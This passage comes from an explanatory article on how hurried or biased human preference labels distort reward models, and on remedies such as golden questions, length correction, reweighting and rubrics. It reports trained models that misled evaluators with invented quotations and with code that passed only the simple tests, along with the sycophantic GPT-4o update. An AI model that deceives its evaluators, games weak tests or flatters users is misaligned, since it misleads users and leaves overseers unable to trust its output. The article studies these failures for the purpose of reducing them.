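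Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments or one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
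|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' output more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. The error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

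The trained question-answering model's arguments were more consistent and its evidence more persuasive. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the simple tests that people tend to write. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

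Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lower effort doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually being correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

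The study is weaker evidence about hurried labelling, because the time limits applied to the people who evaluated the finished models, not to those who supplied the training data. In the setup with the largest rise in errors, the labels came from people who had worked without a time limit, so removing the limit was evidently not enough to produce a reward that tracked correctness.

Evaluators also had only three minutes for a passage of roughly 3,750 words, which would take more than seven minutes to read even at 500 words a minute. They had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. With more time, they might have caught the invented quotations. Wen and colleagues call their limits decent but say it would be worth testing evaluators who are more capable or less capable.

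The programming experiment used a reward for passing two tests, which isn't a preference label, although its correlation with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63). With only ten evaluators, the rise in errors on programming was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence for question answering was stronger (p = 0.003 for both rewards). All the models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and evaluators judged only whether an answer was right, which is simpler than most preference labelling.

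### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" of what went wrong was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may each have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

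The amplification formula shows how a fairly small change in the mix could do this. Suppose the main signal takes 0.1 off the score of a flattering response and the thumbs signal adds 0.3. (OpenAI hasn't published the real values.) If the thumbs signal gets 10% of the weight, a flattering response scores 0.06 lower overall, and training at β = 0.05 reduces flattery from 20% of responses to 7%. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, a flattering response scores 0.06 higher, and the same training raises flattery from 20% to 45%. Training starts to increase flattery once the weight passes 25%, even if neither signal changes.

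A user who gives a thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it with another, so the thumbs-up isn't a preference label in the strict sense. But that user usually wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy when people rate responses to their own prompts.

Similar feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that training has made it sycophantic. The standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

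OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to its training rewards and released a markedly more sycophantic model. It hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without those ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

The same month, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a family of open models and reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena (now Arena). The version that people could download was different.

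In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena added the public version to its site and released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's responses in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control, and the public version ranked 32nd shortly afterwards.

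Style may not explain the whole 30-place gap. Adjusting for length and markdown lowered the experimental version by only three places. Arena's later adjustment for emojis and tone also lowered its rank, so those features may account for some of the rest. The experimental version may also have given better answers in conversation. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models were often marginal, so a small difference in appeal could shift a model by many ranks.

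Meta hasn't said how it tuned the experimental version. Its announcement describes reinforcement learning and DPO for Maverick in general, without mentioning LMArena votes. The Decoder inferred from the style of the responses that Meta had tuned the model for the leaderboard. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He was referring to the use of different models for different benchmarks, which doesn't show what data Meta trained them on. The case is evidence that a developer can produce a version that voters like much more, but not that training on preference labels was the reason they liked it.

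### Newer models

There is less public evidence on the models that have replaced GPT-4o and Llama 4. In 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that combines human preference with factual accuracy. A model that ranks lower when accuracy is included has probably gained votes for something else, but its style may come from written examples, AI labels or a deliberate choice by the developer rather than from training on human preference labels.

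To measure the effect of preference labels, researchers need versions of the same model from before and after training on them, as Wen and colleagues had. Companies generally don't release these intermediate versions of their largest commercial models. A developer that has them could train one copy on labels made in three minutes and another on labels made in thirty, then count how often each is confidently wrong.

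## What reduces the distortion, and at what cost?

Thirty minutes of a labeller's time costs ten times as much as three, so a developer needs to know how much accuracy the extra time buys. In the drift-diffusion example where the worse response has a confident opening, each step up in care buys less than the last:

| Threshold (evidence wanted) | Average time | Picks the better response |
|---|---|---|
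| 1 | 0.8 units | 46% |
| 2 | 3.3 units | 79% |
| 3 | 6.0 units | 92% |

The first step quadruples the time and adds 33 percentage points. The second nearly doubles the time again and adds 13.

A longer time limit helps only if labellers use the extra time to read or check. Those paid per comparison earn more by finishing early, so the extra time may change little on its own.

### Questions with known answers

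Labellers skip more words towards the end of a response, so a developer can test whether they read the ending. A test might pair two guides to jump-starting a car that are identical until the last line, where one contradicts its own opening. Anyone who reads both to the end can see which is better. A labeller who skips the ending half the time, and guesses whenever they skip it, has a 75% chance of passing one such test but only a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. If ten tasks in every hundred are tests, the developer pays for 100 judgments and gets 90 new labels, so each new label costs about 11% more.

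Tasks with a known answer are called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked out which ones suit preference labelling. The answer should be clear, because a "wrong" choice on a close pair is poor evidence of carelessness. The question should also look like ordinary work, or labellers will take care only when they spot a test. To find candidates, the researchers had a reward model estimate each response's chance of winning, and kept the pairs furthest from an even split:

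certainty = |P(A chosen) − 0.5|

On most of the six human-labelled datasets tested, the most certain tenth of one reward model's predictions matched people's choices more than 90% of the time. Experts could then pick the final questions from that tenth.

In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, Liu and colleagues compared these questions with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Labellers who answered every golden question correctly did better on the remaining pairs than those who missed at least one, and the gap was wider than with the obvious checks. So the disguised questions were better at identifying careful labellers. The comparison doesn't show whether a bonus would make careless labellers try harder.

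### Paying for care

A developer could pay a base wage plus a bonus to everyone who passes. More golden questions should make the test more reliable, but labellers who are almost sure to pass can put in less effort until passing becomes uncertain again. In the researchers' model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a little more than half. If effort stayed fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially.

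Many pairs have no known answer. For these, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways to measure care. An expert can label some of the same pairs, or the labeller can unknowingly judge some pairs twice. Let η be the share of pairs that a labeller judges carefully, with coin flips for the rest:

P(agrees with expert) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

P(repeats own choice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

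Here p is the chance that a careful labeller picks response A, p_e is the chance that the expert picks it, and δ is how often even a careful labeller's second answer is effectively a guess.

If p and p_e are both 70%, a fully careful labeller agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. If δ is 0.2, the same careful labeller makes the same choice on 90% of repeated pairs. With these values, telling a fully careful labeller from one who is careful on 80% of pairs takes roughly 50 times as many expert-checked pairs as repeated pairs.

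On three real preference datasets, the researchers estimate that an expert would have to inspect about 100 to 500 labels per labeller, even under optimistic assumptions. They point out that a company able to afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

Repetition may be a weaker signal than hoped. In the small test described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days. If they had all been fully careful, δ would be 0.64. Repetition would still beat the expert in the example above. But a low score could reflect a weak preference as easily as carelessness, and filtering on it can remove a minority who answered sincerely.

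The paper also proves that pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better than an all-or-nothing bonus as the number of checks grows. The comparison is based on how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe quality directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts that shortfall to about a quarter of its original size when pay rises steadily with quality, while going from 25 checks to 100 with a bonus cuts it to about 42%. These results come from a model of effort and pay, and real labellers may be less calculating.

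### Why careful labellers can pass and still be biased

Both papers model a careless label as noise and a careful one as a sample of what people in general prefer. If they favour confident openings, the ideal labeller in these models does too.

Paying for consistency could even reward biased labellers. When two responses are equally good and one has a confident opening, the strongly biased labeller from the first section (b = 2) would repeat their choice 79% of the time. An unbiased labeller would repeat theirs 50% of the time, and so would look less careful and earn less.

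Golden questions picked by a reward model have a related weakness. If the model's score is quality plus a bonus for style, its most confident predictions will be for pairs where the better response also has the more attractive style. A labeller who always chooses the longer, bolder response would pass many of those tests. Catching this labeller requires pairs in which style and substance conflict, such as the two leap-year answers, and someone who knows which answer is right. This is feasible for factual questions but much harder for something like a letter of condolence.

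Expert labellers help because they can see differences in quality that others miss. Suppose the worse response has an attractive feature worth 0.5 and the real gap in quality is 2. A labeller who can't see the gap picks the better response 38% of the time, while an expert who sees it fully picks it 82% of the time. The expert may like the feature just as much, so expertise does little when the responses are equally accurate. Expert labelling is also expensive.

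### Subtracting length from the score

A developer can also leave the labels alone and correct the reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out the procedure that several published methods share:

1. Score a large set of responses with the reward model, and measure their length and other surface features.
2. Find the linear formula that best predicts the score from those features. Its coefficient for length, g, estimates how much extra length adds to the score.
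3. Calculate a corrected score: original score − g × length.

Suppose a length correction subtracts 0.3 points from a reward model's score for every 100 words in a response. A 400-word response with a score of 2.0 drops to 0.8, and a 200-word response with a score of 1.6 drops to 1.0, so the shorter one now scores higher. That is an improvement if the extra 200 words were padding, but a mistake if they included a necessary warning. The correction requires no new labels and no retraining of the reward model.

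Subtracting the estimated effect of length will also always seem to work on the responses used to estimate that effect. Lamparth and colleagues therefore re-tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve instead of a straight line. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models.

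That figure pools all the prompts. Requests for essays get long responses and requests for dates get short ones, so the overall correlation with length can vanish while a correlation remains among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones compared in training. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses within prompts, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. On school maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer responses. When the corrected scores were used to pick the best of several maths answers, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

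### Reweighting the training data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) change how much each labelled pair counts in training. They test the result on RM-Bench, which has three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one in markdown. For each question, the benchmark compares every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one, and classes the comparisons by style alone. A comparison is "easy" if the right response has the more elaborate style, "normal" if the styles match, and "hard" if the wrong response has the more elaborate style. For example, a short, correct leap-year answer paired with a long, bulleted, wrong one would count as hard.

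A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on easy, normal and hard comparisons. The researchers' ordinary reward model, trained on the Skywork data, scored 87.6% on the easy ones, 70.6% on the normal ones and 42.4% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

To find out which training pairs cause this, they sample many slightly altered copies of the reward model that still fit the training data. They then check whether copies that do better on a particular training pair also do better on each part of RM-Bench:

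χ = −Cov(loss on the benchmark part, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative χ means that giving the pair more weight should reduce the loss, or error, on that part of the benchmark. Using the χ for every pair, the researchers solve for the smallest set of weight adjustments that should raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones. They then retrain the reward model with the new weights. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs get a negative weight, and the researchers swap the labels on those pairs so that the new model learns to prefer the response that originally lost.

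The researchers also tried a simpler rule that gave less weight to pairs with a longer winner and more to pairs with a longer loser. The table compares the two methods in a single training run, with RewardBench 2 as a broader check:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% (−13.6) | 68.7% (−1.3) | 54.3% (+12.2) | 72.5% (−1.5) |
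| Length only | 46.3% (−41.3) | 66.7% (−3.3) | 72.0% (+30.0) | 64.6% (−9.4) |

Over five runs, patterning raised accuracy by 14.2 points on hard comparisons and lowered it by 14.0 on easy ones. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The new reward model makes about as many mistakes as the old one, but its mistakes depend less on style. That can still be useful, because reinforcement learning amplifies errors that consistently favour one style.

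The length-only rule gained more on hard comparisons by creating the opposite bias, so its reward model did better when the right response was the plainer one. The researchers matched the rule's strength to patterning's weights and didn't tune it, so this isn't a fair test of length correction in general. A weaker version might have done much better.

Patterning had a serious side effect on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. RM-Bench includes such requests to test whether a reward model prefers a helpful answer to a refusal, and accuracy on the easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs little weight, or swapped them, partly because the full answer was so much longer. Restoring their normal weight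 recovered about two thirds of the loss without reducing the gain on hard comparisons.

A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, avoided nearly all of this damage. It gained 10.2 points on hard comparisons and 1.7 points overall, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2 and swapped 18% of the labels.

The method also seems to correct for length more than for layout. Among training pairs of similar length, its weights were almost unrelated to lists or headings.

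Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, and each target also required a full retraining. The weights worked nearly as well on a larger model from the same family and even better on a smaller one, but the gain on a Llama model was only 2.8 points. *SteerRM* suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model without retraining it, and its best reported gain was 13.2 points.

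The researchers also used RM-Bench to set the target for patterning, so gains on it are partly by design. They consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it isn't a fully independent test either.

Better data can avoid the trade-off, but producing it takes much more labour. Skywork-Reward-V2 used both human and machine labour to select 26 million preference pairs. One of the resulting reward models scored 97.0% on easy comparisons, 95.0% on normal ones and 86.5% on hard ones, in figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce.

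### Fixing one bias can feed another

RM-Bench tests a reward model on existing responses. Lamparth and colleagues argue that corrections go wrong when a chat model writes new responses during training. Surface features tend to occur together, so discouraging one can encourage another.

Because hedging takes words, a penalty on length alone can make a model sound more certain. Suppose half of a model's responses are long and half are short, and that 60% of the long ones hedge but only 20% of the short ones do. Overall, 40% hedge. If the penalty makes 90% of responses short and the hedging rate for each length stays the same, only 24% will hedge.

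No score calculated on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect this. The proof uses four cases with identical reward scores, features and true quality on the test set, but different starting chat models. After training, the same correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but increases another bias in the second, only moves the problem in the third, and makes responses worse in the fourth. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. Telling the cases apart requires training the chat model with and without the correction, then measuring the quality and several features of its responses.

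In their main experiment, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from a recent reward model's score and trained four copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, at each setting.

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
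| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, training left trivia accuracy and confidence unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

The result is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points, so the pressure to be brief may have harmed the answers directly. The penalties were also fixed in advance rather than estimated from the reward model's bias, so they may have been too strong. The test covered only one small model and one reward model, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

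A separate analysis covered 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing personal conflicts. Responses that sided with a person at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery too, although it didn't do so measurably in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. This adds training runs to a method that otherwise takes little compute, and it can still miss a feature that nobody thought to track.

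### Replacing the labeller with an AI judge

An AI judge is cheap and reads each response to the end without tiring, but it may have a stronger bias. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold type was about b = 2.1, compared with the 0.2 used here for a labeller. Suppose one response is better by 1, the other has bold type, and the judge is twice as sensitive as the labeller to differences in quality. The labeller then picks the better response 69% of the time and the judge 48%. Without the bold type, the labeller would pick it 73% of the time and the judge 88%.

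Stripping the markdown from both responses before the judge compares them would be an easy way to prevent bias from formatting, but the judge would also miss formatting that helps the reader. It would not address bias from tone.

AI scoring doesn't reliably treat hedged answers fairly. The reward model in the capital-city test penalised hedged answers far more than labellers' choices seemed to warrant. Wang and colleagues report that Fein and others found persistent biases related to uncertainty in five reward models, including recent ones. Those models learned from preference labels, so a general chat model acting as judge might behave differently. Before relying on a chat model's labels, a developer can test it by giving it hedged, correct answers alongside confident, wrong ones.

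### Rubrics and checkable outcomes as rewards

Training can also replace the overall preference with a rubric. For the jump-starting instructions, a grader might award one point for the right clamp order and another for a safety warning, and the total becomes the reward. This rubric defines much of what "helpful" means and gives no points for sounding sure.

Style can still affect the total score, because some rubrics award points for structure, as the lawyers' did, and style can mislead a grader about the other points. Suppose a grader wrongly gives a flawed answer the point for clamp order 10% of the time when the answer hedges and 20% of the time when it sounds confident. Confident wording then raises the flawed answer's average score by 0.1 points. With the penalty for drifting from the starting model at β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of confident wording in those flawed answers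 by about seven, enough to raise its frequency from 20% to 65%.

Lamparth and colleagues' theory also covers rubric scores and automatic checks, but their training experiment used a reward model built from preferences. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a rubric-trained model gains from style in practice.

Checking the outcome directly avoids these problems, but only if the check covers what matters. Wen and colleagues used two simple tests as a reward for programming, but the tests covered too little, and the trained model's code misled evaluators.

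A developer can also combine a correctness check with a reward model. If each supplies half the reward and the reward model adds 0.2 for a list, a correct answer with a list still earns 0.1 more than one without. At β = 0.05, this raises the share of correct answers that contain lists from 20% to 65%, the same increase as for confident wording in the rubric example.

The table shows which problems each remedy addresses.

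| Remedy | Haste | Unclear instructions | Confident tone | Layout and length | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Yes, if labellers use it | No | Partly | Partly | Fewer labels for the same money |
| Known-answer questions | Yes | Partly | Only if some wrong answers sound confident | Only if some wrong answers look better | Paying for answers already known |
| Pay tied to consistency | Yes | No | No, and may reward the bias | No, and may reward the bias | Duplicate labels and bonuses |
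| Expert labellers | No | No | Yes, where knowledge exposes errors | Partly, for the same reason | High pay and few candidates |
| Length correction | No | No | No, and may make it worse | Length only | Penalises detail that readers need |
| Patterning | No | No | Not tested | Mainly length | Computing time and lower accuracy on easy comparisons |
| AI judges | Yes | Partly | Depends on the judge | Often worse | The judge's own biases |
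| Rubric rewards | Partly | Yes, if the criteria are specific | Partly | Partly | Writing and testing a rubric for each kind of task |
| Checkable outcomes | Yes | Yes, for what the check covers | Yes, for what the check covers | Yes, for what the check covers | Unavailable for most conversation |
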